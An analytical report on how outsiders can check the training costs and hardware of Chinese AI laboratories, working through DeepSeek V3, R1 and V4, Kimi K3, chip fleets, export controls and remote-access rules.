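The check is much better at ruling out large errors than small ones. If the final run had cost $100 million, it would have used 50 million GPU-hours at $2 each. With the reported number of tokens, DeepSeek's chips would then have run at under 2% of their 16-bit peak throughout pre-training. At normal utilisation, the model would have needed nearly 280 trillion tokens, more than eight times as many as DeepSeek used for its much larger V4. Neither is credible, so the run could have cost twice the reported figure, or perhaps a little more, but not twenty times as much.

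Nobody outside DeepSeek is known to have repeated the run. Doing so would take several million dollars and a copy of the training data, which the company has not published. SemiAnalysis, the most detailed critic of DeepSeek's account, disputed the conclusions people drew from the reported cost but did not offer its own count of the GPU hours. The best outside support for the figure is still the arithmetic and the similar numbers from other laboratories' runs.

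DeepSeek's claim that it never had to return to an earlier saved state covers only the run that succeeded. If DeepSeek had abandoned an earlier attempt at V3, it could fairly have counted the cost of that attempt as research and left it out of the reported total.

### Why Llama took eleven times as many hours

Llama's 30.84 million GPU-hours would have cost about $62 million at $2 each. V3 cost far less to train because it uses many fewer parameters on each token.

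Zhao and colleagues report that V3 uses 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama. V3 also uses fewer than a dense model with 72 billion parameters, which is about a ninth of its size but uses 394 billion operations per token. V3 needs less arithmetic because it is sparse, meaning that it uses only a few experts at a time. However, the chips must still hold all 671 billion parameters in memory, and sparsity adds traffic between chips.

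The benefit of low precision is harder to see. Meta trained Llama in a 16-bit format, and each of its chips did about 342 trillion useful operations per second. DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for V3, and each of its chips did about 343 trillion. The chips were about equally productive, probably because 8-bit arithmetic made up for the time DeepSeek's chips lost to communication. At most it halved the run, since the hardware's peak speed is twice as high in 8 bits as in 16, and 8-bit numbers take half the memory and half the bandwidth between chips. Without it, V3 might have needed up to about 5.3 million chip-hours for pre-training, still less than a fifth of Llama's total.

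Both techniques were public before V3, so a saving of this size did not require secret chips or unreported training. DeepSeek provided evidence that the two could work together at this scale without ruining the model.

### R1's $294,000

The original version of *DeepSeek-R1* gave no compute figure, which made SemiAnalysis suspicious. The expanded version, published in *Nature* in September 2025, reports 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour.

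The experimental version, R1-Zero, took 101,000 of those hours. The final R1 took 41,000, and making its fine-tuning examples took another 5,000. DeepSeek used 512 chips for both models, and the totals match its timings: 198 hours on 512 chips is 101,000 GPU-hours, and 80 hours is 41,000. (The paper also describes those 80 hours as "about 4 days", which would be nearer 49,000, but the difference is worth only about $16,000.)

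R1 was built on V3's base model, so training R1 from scratch cost about $5.9 million on the same assumptions. The $294,000 also leaves out DeepSeek's earlier trials of the method on a model with 30 billion parameters. DeepSeek ran those trials on an older Nvidia chip, the A100, and does not report how many GPU hours they took.

Epoch AI had estimated the cost eight months earlier from what DeepSeek had published by then. Most of the work in this kind of training lies in writing answers and learning from them, so the cost is roughly:

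updates × answers per update × tokens per answer × active parameters × 8 FLOP

The last number is 8 instead of the usual 6 because V3's attention requires an unusually large amount of arithmetic to generate text. Epoch AI could read the number of updates (about 8,000) and the average length of an answer (about 4,000 tokens) from DeepSeek's charts. It had to guess the number of answers per update, so it used the figures from an earlier DeepSeek paper, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. This gave 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $1 million, for R1-Zero. Epoch AI kept $1 million as its estimate for the whole of R1 because it suspected it had guessed too many questions.

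Epoch AI's guess of 65,536 answers per update was far too high. DeepSeek used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers per update. Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers, a hundredth of Epoch AI's total. Yet its reported cost, $202,000, is about a fifth of the estimate. Epoch AI had also underestimated the cost per answer by assuming that the chips would work as efficiently as they had in pre-training. If the average answer was 4,000 tokens long, the chips ran at under 2% of their 16-bit peak. Even at 10,000 tokens, they would have reached only about 4%.

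This would be suspicious in pre-training, where Epoch AI itself had dismissed a utilisation of around 5% as unrealistic. But the settings that DeepSeek disclosed provide a mundane explanation here. R1-Zero wrote 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 updates, so the 198 hours contain 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each. A round cannot end until the longest answer is finished. DeepSeek capped answers at 32,768 tokens for most of the training and at 65,536 after that. At 50 tokens per second, the speed at which Epoch AI says DeepSeek served R1 to users, an answer that hits the cap takes 11 minutes under the first limit and 22 under the second. If at least one answer in every round reached the limit, writing alone would have taken about 143 of the 198 hours, with many chips idle or nearly idle towards the end of each round. That would have left 55 hours for scoring and training.

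So the hours are about what the disclosed settings would produce, though the assumption about the longest answers is a guess. Outsiders can check less here than for V3, because the number of updates can't be inferred from R1's weights, which have the same dimensions as V3's. *Nature*'s reviewers could ask for more detail, but peer review does not involve auditing a company's computer logs. The disclosure still counts against SemiAnalysis's suspicion, because a laboratory hiding a huge reinforcement-learning effort would have had to invent batch sizes, length limits and timings that fit together this well.

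### What DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 add

Outsiders can use V3's pace to roughly estimate the training cost of later models whose size and token count are public. Moonshot AI reported that Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. At V3's pace, that would take about 2.4 million H800 hours, or $4.8 million. This is close to the unofficial $4.6 million figure for K2 Thinking, which may well have covered little more than pre-training.

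The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports DeepSeek V4's active parameter and training token counts from the technical paper. At V3's training efficiency, V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens would take about 7.9 million H800 hours, or $16 million. V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, would have cost about $4 million, less than V3. These estimates cover only pre-training, and either could easily be wrong by a factor of two because V4 has a new architecture and DeepSeek may have trained it on different chips.

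The start of V4's final run is also harder to identify. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models, for subjects such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single student model on what they had learned. V4 depends on those specialists as much as R1 depends on V3, but somebody who wanted to report a low cost could call them preparation and leave them out. If each had cost as much as R1-Zero, ten of them would add about $2 million.

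Failed runs could add further costs. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* translates a report by the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek had a "relatively serious" training failure in mid-2025. An insider said that the company was adapting to different chips at the time and that its staff disagreed about the direction of training. The report gives no cost and relies on unnamed sources. But such a failure uses up chip time and months of engineers' work, and a cost figure calculated the way DeepSeek calculated V3's would leave out both.

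DeepSeek's newest design may also make the rule of thumb less reliable. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that takes in images through a separate component and splits its main network into an encoder and a decoder. If some tokens pass through more of the network than others, a single active-parameter count is no longer enough to estimate training compute accurately.

Moonshot disclosed less about Kimi K3 when it announced the model in July 2026 than DeepSeek did about V3. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the active parameters, training data and training methods as undisclosed, though Moonshot promised a technical report. A later paper lists 104 billion active parameters. At V3's cost per active parameter, training K3 on each trillion tokens would cost about $1 million, so its pre-training might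 have cost $15 million if Moonshot used 15 trillion tokens, or $40 million if it used 40 trillion.

Moonshot said that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, measured by how much the model improved for a given amount of compute. Outsiders cannot turn this ratio into a cost without knowing how much compute K3 used. A laboratory that becomes 2.5 times as efficient can spend less on the same model or the same amount on a better one. K3 has almost three times V3's active parameters, which suggests that Moonshot did not choose to spend less.

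## From one training run to a laboratory's total compute

The GPU-hours in a cost claim cover one successful run, but a laboratory also uses chips for experiments, failed runs, generating training data and serving users. To get from V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours to DeepSeek's total compute, an outsider has to know what share of chip time a laboratory usually spends on final runs, or count the chips another way.

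### The share of research compute that goes into final runs

The best-studied case is OpenAI in 2024, when it rented nearly all of its compute. Epoch AI took the spending totals from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The reports listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving, and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings the research total to $2 billion and the combined total for research and training to $5 billion.

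It then estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models that OpenAI released or announced from spring 2024 to spring 2025. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The middle of those ranges gives roughly $400 million. Together, the final runs cost about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion. The $5 billion is not exact, because the investor documents date from September 2024 and include a forecast for the last quarter. The two-year assumption matters less, since the share would be 12% with one year and 8% with three.

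Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed what they spent on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those sums with the estimated cost of the models each company had released:

| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
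|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Z.ai's true share is probably lower, because its total leaves out the equipment it owns. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%.

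DeepSeek's share might differ for several reasons. A company behind the frontier can skip experiments whose results it already knows from others, which raises the share. Denain and Wu expected to see this in both Chinese companies but found it, at most, in MiniMax. DeepSeek also designs new architectures, which lowers the share. Patel and colleagues report that one component of V3, a way of storing what the model has read in much less memory, took a team several months. Finally, DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, whereas the three companies in the table rent most or all of their research compute. Unlike a renter, which can stop paying for chips it doesn't need, an owner keeps its chips even when they are idle, so its fleet may be much larger than its research requires.

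### SemiAnalysis's 50,000 chips

Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to "around 50,000 Hopper GPUs". About 10,000 were H800s and 10,000 were H100s. The remaining 30,000 were presumably H20s, the only Hopper chips that China could still buy at the time, and DeepSeek had more of them on order. The chips were housed at more than one site, and DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer. The two companies used them for trading, research, training and serving models. SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate.

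Counting chips this way exaggerates how much training the fleet could do, because an H20 does only about 15% as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100. If 30,000 of the chips were H20s, the fleet could do as much arithmetic as about 24,500 H100s.

Some of the background to SemiAnalysis's estimate makes a large fleet plausible, but it doesn't establish the figure of 50,000. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any export controls, so it had the money and the interest early. DeepSeek claimed in job advertisements to have access to tens of thousands of GPUs. Nvidia had made over a million chips for the Chinese market in nine months, so many were available to buy. For the 50,000 figure itself, SemiAnalysis writes "we believe" and refers readers to its Accelerator Model, a paid product. It gives no source for the 10,000 banned H100s, the most serious item on the list.

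The dollar figures add little support for the chip count, because they look like that count multiplied by standard prices. The prices are reasonable, since the two sums together, spread over four years, come to about $1.45 per chip-hour, below the $2 rent that DeepSeek assumed for V3. SemiAnalysis says it is "confident" only that spending on GPUs exceeded $500 million. At the estimate's own price of about $32,000 per chip, servers included, $500 million would buy about 16,000 chips, not 50,000.

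V3's reported training run is very small beside such a fleet:

2,048 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 4% of the chips

2,788,000 GPU-hours ÷ 50,000 chips ≈ 56 hours

In principle, the fleet could have done all of V3's training in under two and a half days, but in practice the chips were in different places and most were probably slow H20s. The 20,000 faster ones alone would have needed about six days. A laboratory that owned only the 2,048 chips could have trained V3 in the reported 57 days, and so could one that owned 50,000 and set 4% of them aside. The published run therefore doesn't prove that DeepSeek had few chips, and evidence of a large fleet wouldn't prove the report false.

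The research shares don't support the large fleet either. If V3's GPU-hours were 9.6% of DeepSeek's research compute for a year, as at OpenAI, the total would be 29 million hours, which about 3,300 chips running continuously could supply. DeepSeek's other releases that year would raise the number of chips, but hardly to 50,000. With that many, V3 would have taken 0.6% of the year's capacity. Perhaps High-Flyer's trading and DeepSeek's experiments used an unusually large share, many of the H20s had only just arrived, or the estimate is too high. These explanations are hard to tell apart without knowing when DeepSeek got its chips.

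### How large are the laboratories' fleets?

Much better evidence exists for American companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute available to five of them, using financial filings, studies of data centres and the companies' own statements about electrical power. It covers no Chinese laboratory. For MiniMax and Z.ai, however, the spending they disclosed gives a rough idea, if one assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour and chips that run all year:

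| Laboratory | Date | Compute, in H100 equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | End of 2024 | 386,000 | Power capacity |
| OpenAI | End of 2025 | 1.74 million | Power capacity |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | 1.19 million | Mixed evidence |
| DeepSeek and High-Flyer | January 2025 | 24,500 | SemiAnalysis's count, with 30,000 H20s converted |
| Z.ai, research only | 2024–25 | 12,300 | Spending on rented compute |
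| MiniMax, research only | 2024–25 | 8,000 | Spending on rented compute |

The last two rows could be about a third lower or higher, since rents varied from about $1.50 to $3, and they leave out the chips that serve users. Even so, the gap with OpenAI is far larger than these uncertainties. At the start of 2025 DeepSeek had about 6% of OpenAI's compute if SemiAnalysis was right, and less if it had overestimated. The size of DeepSeek's fleet makes almost no difference to the ranking of the two companies by total compute, though it matters a great deal for whether DeepSeek broke the law and how efficient it is.

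### Chip sales, smuggling and official accusations

One could also start from the number of chips in China and ask how many a single laboratory might have. The legal supply has changed repeatedly. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, began to consider exports of the H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The H200 is a Hopper chip as fast at arithmetic as the H100, and a Chinese laboratory that has H200s in late 2026 may have bought them lawfully.

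Official claims do little to establish how many chips DeepSeek has. The House committee was repeating a report when it gave its figure of over 60,000, and Nvidia's reply addressed legality, not the number of chips.

Michael Kratsios of the White House made a more specific charge against Moonshot in July 2026, within a week of K3's release. He wrote that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", and had "likely" used them for training. The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) states the charge as fact in its headline, but the article reports only his accusation. Kratsios gave no quantity, and neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

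A report by the technology publication The Information soon supported part of this. According to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, which summarises the report, Moonshot trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips and had to combine capacity from at least two Chinese cloud companies because no single one had enough. Its engineers also had to speed up the connections between separate data centres. A company with a large secret stock of Blackwells would be unlikely to do this. If the report is right, Moonshot used restricted chips but was short of them.

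In November, Bloomberg obtained documents about a contract under which Moonshot would rent 32 servers with Blackwell B300 chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot disputes the documents. Such a server normally holds eight chips, so the contract would cover 256 chips, equivalent to about 600 H100s. A cluster of that size is useful for research, but at the per-chip speed of V3's training run, it would need more than six months to train V3, let alone K3. Even if the documents are genuine, most of the compute behind K3 came from somewhere else.

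Chips smuggled through intermediaries are even harder to count. In November 2026 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, over allegations that it had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian unit had rented 18 megawatts of data-centre capacity. If its chips used as much power as OpenAI's do in Epoch AI's figures, that capacity could run between 9,000 and 17,000 H100 equivalents. But renting the capacity doesn't prove that the chips were there. When Indonesian police searched another Megaspeed unit, they found "unused racks, no Nvidia GPUs".

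Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese customers remotely, so adding estimates of smuggled chips to estimates of rented chips may count some chips twice.

### Chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad

A count of chips inside China misses those that Chinese laboratories use in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains how this became common. In October 2023 the US prohibited exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but the rule did not expressly cover renting out time on a chip. Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips but could apparently use them over the internet. Data centres went up in neighbouring countries to meet the demand, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips.

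In May 2026, the Commerce Department reminded exporters that they needed a licence to sell such chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries (Tolomia, 2026). Chinese companies still seemed free to rent the chips from a data centre that someone else owned.

Moonshot relies on rented compute more than most laboratories do. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, quotes an unnamed person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations as saying that it rents the compute it trains its models on and looks for overseas providers first. According to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026), in the autumn of 2026 it had a $150 million contract to use B300 chips in Indonesia and had agreed to pay about half in advance, whereas 15% is typical. A customer accepts such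 terms when it has few alternatives. The $150 million is also four to ten times what K3's pre-training would have cost at V3's pace, which again suggests that a laboratory needs much more compute than a single run uses.

Moonshot dropped the contract within days of a new American rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence when a data centre outside the US provides "a significant volume of computing power" to a company headquartered in China. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

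The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". To get a chip's score in these units, one multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation:

H100: 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Reuters rounds this to 750. Training V3 on 750 H100s would take about five months, so a laboratory could still produce a model of that kind without anyone needing a licence. But K3 has 104 billion active parameters, and at V3's pace its pre-training would take about 14 months if it used 15 trillion tokens, or three years if it used 40 trillion.

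The rule adds together data centres that share computing resources or workloads, and it covers access through intermediaries, so a laboratory might not avoid the rule by renting 700 chips from each of several providers. The chips in a large training run must exchange data constantly, which would make it very difficult to divide the run between unconnected providers. Experiments, data generation and serving are much easier to divide. The rule therefore constrains the final runs of large models most, though these use only a minority of research compute.

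Overseas compute may also become harder to observe, because the agency now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited renting chips to Chinese companies. This gives both the providers and their customers a reason not to disclose past contracts.

### What the predicted delays suggest

The person who described Moonshot's operations to Reuters said that the company expected the usual six months between major releases to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all overseas compute, and that capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. In that case, the next flagship model, K4, might arrive around the middle of 2027.

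This prediction gives a rough estimate of how much Moonshot depends on chips abroad. Suppose that the amount of compute it needs for a release stays the same and that compute alone sets the pace. If losing the overseas chips doubles the time, those chips must have supplied half of the compute. Some of the work, such as designing the model or preparing data, takes the same time however many chips there are. If that work takes *f* months of each cycle, then:

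overseas share = 1 − (6 − *f*) ÷ (12 − *f*)

The share is 60% with two such months and 75% with four. So if the prediction is right, a count of Moonshot's chips in China would miss at least half of the compute it needs for a new model.

The prediction comes from one unnamed person and may not be sound. A second unnamed person told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had also slowed Moonshot down, and if the company is late for several reasons, it may prefer to stress the one that Washington caused. The calculation also concerns the compute that Moonshot planned to use for K4, reportedly a much larger model than K3. Moonshot may have relied less on overseas chips for K3, although *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites The Information as saying that they were decisive for that model too. That claim need not conflict with the report that K3's compute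 came from Chinese cloud companies, since such companies also operate data centres abroad.

Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is weaker evidence. The company missed its planned November 2026 release date, but the rule had been in force for only a few days by then, so it cannot explain much of the delay so far. One of Reuters' sources thought the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

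K4's release date will be a better test, though not immediately. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027, so Moonshot could release K4 in January without having lost much compute. If it kept releasing models every six months through the rest of 2027, it would either have depended less on foreign chips than its insiders say or have found other chips. Hess's *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (2026) describes a search already under way for capacity in Europe, where the new threshold also applies, and the second of Reuters' sources says Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

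## What technical reports reveal about a laboratory's hardware

Engineers design a large model around the chips they expect to use, so a detailed technical report is also evidence about hardware. V3 is a good test case because DeepSeek named the chip it used, the H800. Outsiders can ask whether V3's design suits that chip and whether it would have been different on a better one.

### How V3's design fits the H800

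Nvidia weakened its two chips for China, the H800 and the H20, in different ways to satisfy US rules. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a study of how to measure usable computing power, lists the specifications of the H100, the H20 and Huawei's Ascend 910B. Zhao and colleagues give the link speed of the H800, which otherwise matches the H100 for AI work.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (GB per second) | Links within a server, both directions (GB per second) |
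|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4,000 | 900 |
| Ascend 910B | 295 to 376 | 64 | 1,600 | 392 |

*Ascend to Science* (2026) gives the lower speed for the 910B. The two papers' figures may differ because Huawei sold several versions of the chip.

Slow links are a particular problem for a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek spread the 256 experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so a token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. Inside a server, data travels over NVLink, which Nvidia slowed down on the H800. Between servers, it travels over InfiniBand at about 50 GB per second for each chip. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, moving the data took about as long as the calculation, so a chip that did one and then the other would have spent only about half its time calculating.

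DeepSeek's main remedy was a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets a chip calculate for one small batch of text while it exchanges data for another. DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one batch, in which the model makes its predictions, with the backward pass of the other, in which training works out the corrections.

DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processor units on each H800 chip to send, forward and receive data, so 15% of the units did none of the model's main arithmetic. Its engineers called this inefficient and asked chipmakers to build separate hardware for the job.

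They also limited how far a token can travel. A token's eight experts could be in eight different servers, which would require eight transfers over InfiniBand. V3's router may only choose experts in up to four servers. The token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then passes it on to the right chips inside. DeepSeek measured NVLink's practical speed at 160 GB per second, 3.2 times that of InfiniBand, so NVLink can deliver a token to about 3.2 experts in the time InfiniBand takes to bring it to one server:

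4 servers × 3.2 experts ≈ 13 experts

V3 uses only eight, so NVLink can keep up despite its reduced speed.

DeepSeek sends data to the experts in FP8, a format that uses 8 bits per number instead of 16, which halves the outbound traffic. The results return in 16 bits to preserve accuracy, so the round trip takes three bytes per number instead of four.

DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training. This common technique splits a single multiplication across several chips, which must then exchange results in every layer. Zhao and colleagues say it was inefficient because of the H800's limited NVLink speed.

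These design choices all fit the H800, but most would also save money on H100s. The overlap, the routing limit and the 8-bit transfers mainly address the limits of InfiniBand, which was about as fast in DeepSeek's cluster as in a typical H100 cluster. Only the decision to avoid tensor parallelism responds directly to Nvidia's cut in NVLink bandwidth. If the report had not named the chip, an outsider could have guessed that DeepSeek trained V3 on many servers with modest connections between them, but could not confidently have ruled out H100s.

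The details of DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic also don't show whether it had the H100s that SemiAnalysis suspected, as well as H800s. DeepSeek found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in one test. Its engineers worked around this by moving the partial sums to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 multiplications. Somebody who had never used a Hopper chip would be unlikely to know about the flaw, but Zhao and colleagues describe it as common to Hopper chips, which include both the H800 and the H100.

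Zhao and colleagues make one direct statement about scarcity. They designed V3's network to connect up to 16,384 chips, but "due to policy and regulatory constraints" DeepSeek installed just over 2,000. If this is right, DeepSeek wanted a larger cluster but could not fill it. This is somewhat at odds with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 10,000 H800s, although the others could have been in separate clusters. DeepSeek also had a reason to mention the constraints, since doing so makes its engineering look more impressive and its purchases look legal.

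### Attention designs and scarce memory

While a language model writes, it stores some numbers for every token it has already read, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. This store, the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses it. In each of V3's 61 layers, the model stores a compressed list of 512 numbers and another 64 that record the token's position. At two bytes per number, the cache takes:

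(512 + 64) × 2 × 61 = 70,272 bytes per token

Llama 3.1 405B needs 516,096 bytes of memory for each token in a conversation, about seven times as much as DeepSeek-V3. A conversation of 128,000 tokens takes about 66 GB for Llama and 9 GB for V3, on chips with 80 GB. A company that serves V3 can therefore keep many more conversations in memory at once.

Judging by the table of chips, MLA was probably not a response to the export controls. The rules had restricted arithmetic speed and the links between chips, and the H20, which China could still buy, has more and faster memory than the H100. MLA reduces the memory needed to serve a large model, which is expensive for every laboratory.

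The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a counterexample from South Korea, where developers can buy Nvidia's best chips. The government-funded model has 519 billion parameters and also uses MLA. Its developers had about four months and a fixed amount of compute, so they had their own reasons to economise.

V4 compresses the cache much further. *DeepSeek-V4* describes some layers that merge every four tokens into one entry and then consult only the most relevant entries, up to 1,024 in V4-Pro. Other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry. DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens the cache takes about 2% of the memory a common attention design would need. V3's design would need about 70 GB for a text of that length, nearly all the memory of an H800.

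A small cache is especially useful on Huawei's chips, since the memory of the Ascend 910B is less than half as fast as the H100's. V4's design would therefore make sense for a company preparing to serve its models on Ascend, but equally for one that just wanted to offer a million tokens at a reasonable cost. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also accepts a million tokens, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), and saves memory in a different way. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports, from the configuration Moonshot released, that 69 of K3's 93 layers keep a store of fixed size, however long the text, while the other 24 keep a growing cache. Moonshot had already used almost the same proportion in a model with 48 billion parameters. The need to handle long texts probably explains these designs better than any particular chip does.

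### Signs of a move to Chinese chips

When DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, it announced that the model's number format, UE8M0, was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. An 8-bit number covers only a small range, so blocks of numbers share a scale factor that stretches or shrinks them. UE8M0 allows only powers of two as scale factors, which are easy for a chip to apply. The format alone doesn't identify the chip, because V3 already used powers of two for some of its data and Nvidia's Blackwell chips support similar block formats. DeepSeek's announcement is evidence of which chips it planned for, but it doesn't establish which ones it had used.

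Support for Ascend is just as easy to overinterpret, because a model can run on Ascend chips even if none were used to train it. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how to run V3 and R1 on a Huawei system of 384 Ascend chips, but DeepSeek reports that it trained both models on H800s. Serving needs the finished weights and the forward pass, while training also needs the backward pass and requires thousands of chips to exchange gradients for weeks without serious errors.

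The V4 report (April 2026) describes a finer way of overlapping calculation with data transfer between the model's experts, which DeepSeek confirmed worked on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The method made ordinary serving 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast, and some tasks where delay matters up to 1.96 times as fast. One of those tasks is generating answers for reinforcement learning, so Ascend chips could have helped with post-training. But DeepSeek does not claim that they did, and the code it released with the report was for Nvidia chips.

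DeepSeek's description of V4's pre-training gives the learning rates, batch sizes and token counts, but not the type of chip, the number of chips or the hours they ran. The omission is conspicuous because the V3 report gave all three. DeepSeek might have wanted to hide its use of restricted Nvidia chips or an embarrassing experience with Huawei's, or it might just have become more secretive as competition grew, and the omission is consistent with any of these explanations.

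V4's pre-training probably ran mostly on Nvidia chips, judging from the software DeepSeek describes in its technical report. In the backward pass, which takes place only in training, DeepSeek gives every "SM" its own storage buffer. SM stands for streaming multiprocessor, Nvidia's name for a processor unit. DeepSeek also reused its existing 8-bit training software, whereas *Ascend to Science* lists 16-bit and 32-bit speeds for the Ascend 910 chips but no 8-bit floating-point speed. This evidence doesn't show which Nvidia chips DeepSeek used or whether it was allowed to have them.

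One change in V4 might seem to show that DeepSeek had acquired faster links, because it removed V3's limit of four servers per token. DeepSeek's own formula suggests that it could have managed without them. In V4-Pro, an expert performs 6,144 operations for every byte that has to travel, so a link can keep up as long as:

calculation speed ÷ link speed ≤ 6,144 operations per byte

InfiniBand at 50 GB per second could therefore keep up with about 307 trillion operations per second. According to Zhao and colleagues, V3's chips averaged about 385 trillion, counting the work that the rule of thumb leaves out. That is a quarter more than the network could keep up with, so V4-Pro would have run less efficiently on V3's old cluster. It could still have run there, so the missing limit is weak evidence of new hardware.

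V4's training also suffered from sudden jumps in error, and DeepSeek sometimes had to return to an earlier saved state. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers and fixed them by changing the routing and the arithmetic. That explanation does not involve the hardware, which one might otherwise suspect because 36Kr reported a failed run while DeepSeek was adapting to different chips.

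*SLAI T-Rex* provides the best evidence so far that Ascend chips can train V4. It describes post-training that updated all of the model's parameters, which is a much harder test of the chips than serving the model.

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek announced that it was working with Huawei on programming tools for Ascend, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). The Standard's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* adds that DeepSeek was publishing libraries for calculation and communication on Ascend, along with TileLang, a programming language it had already used for V4. Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) reports that the two companies had also worked on a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips. A system of that size is enough to develop and test software, but it has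 a sixteenth as many chips as V3's cluster. Huawei did not expect its newest systems to be widely used for training until 2027.

The cooperation is good evidence that DeepSeek wants to depend less on Nvidia. It may also make future reports harder to interpret, because TileLang supports Nvidia, AMD and Apple hardware as well as Ascend. If DeepSeek writes more of its code in TileLang, the code it publishes with a model will reveal less about the chips behind it.

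### What can outsiders infer about Kimi K3 and GLM?

V3's report was unusually open about hardware. *Buy versus Build an LLM* compares what developers disclosed about their models, and V4 can be added from DeepSeek's report:

| Model | Training tokens | Chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.8 trillion | 2,048 H800s | 2.788 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 33 trillion | Not given | Not given |
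| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | Not given | Not given |
| GLM-4.5 | 23 trillion | Not given | Not given |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | Not given | Not given |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Not given | H100s, number not given | 2.1 million |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 14 trillion | 6,144 of Google's own chips | Not given |

OpenAI and Google also left out important figures, though they had no export controls to worry about. An omission is therefore poor evidence that a Chinese laboratory is hiding illegal chips.

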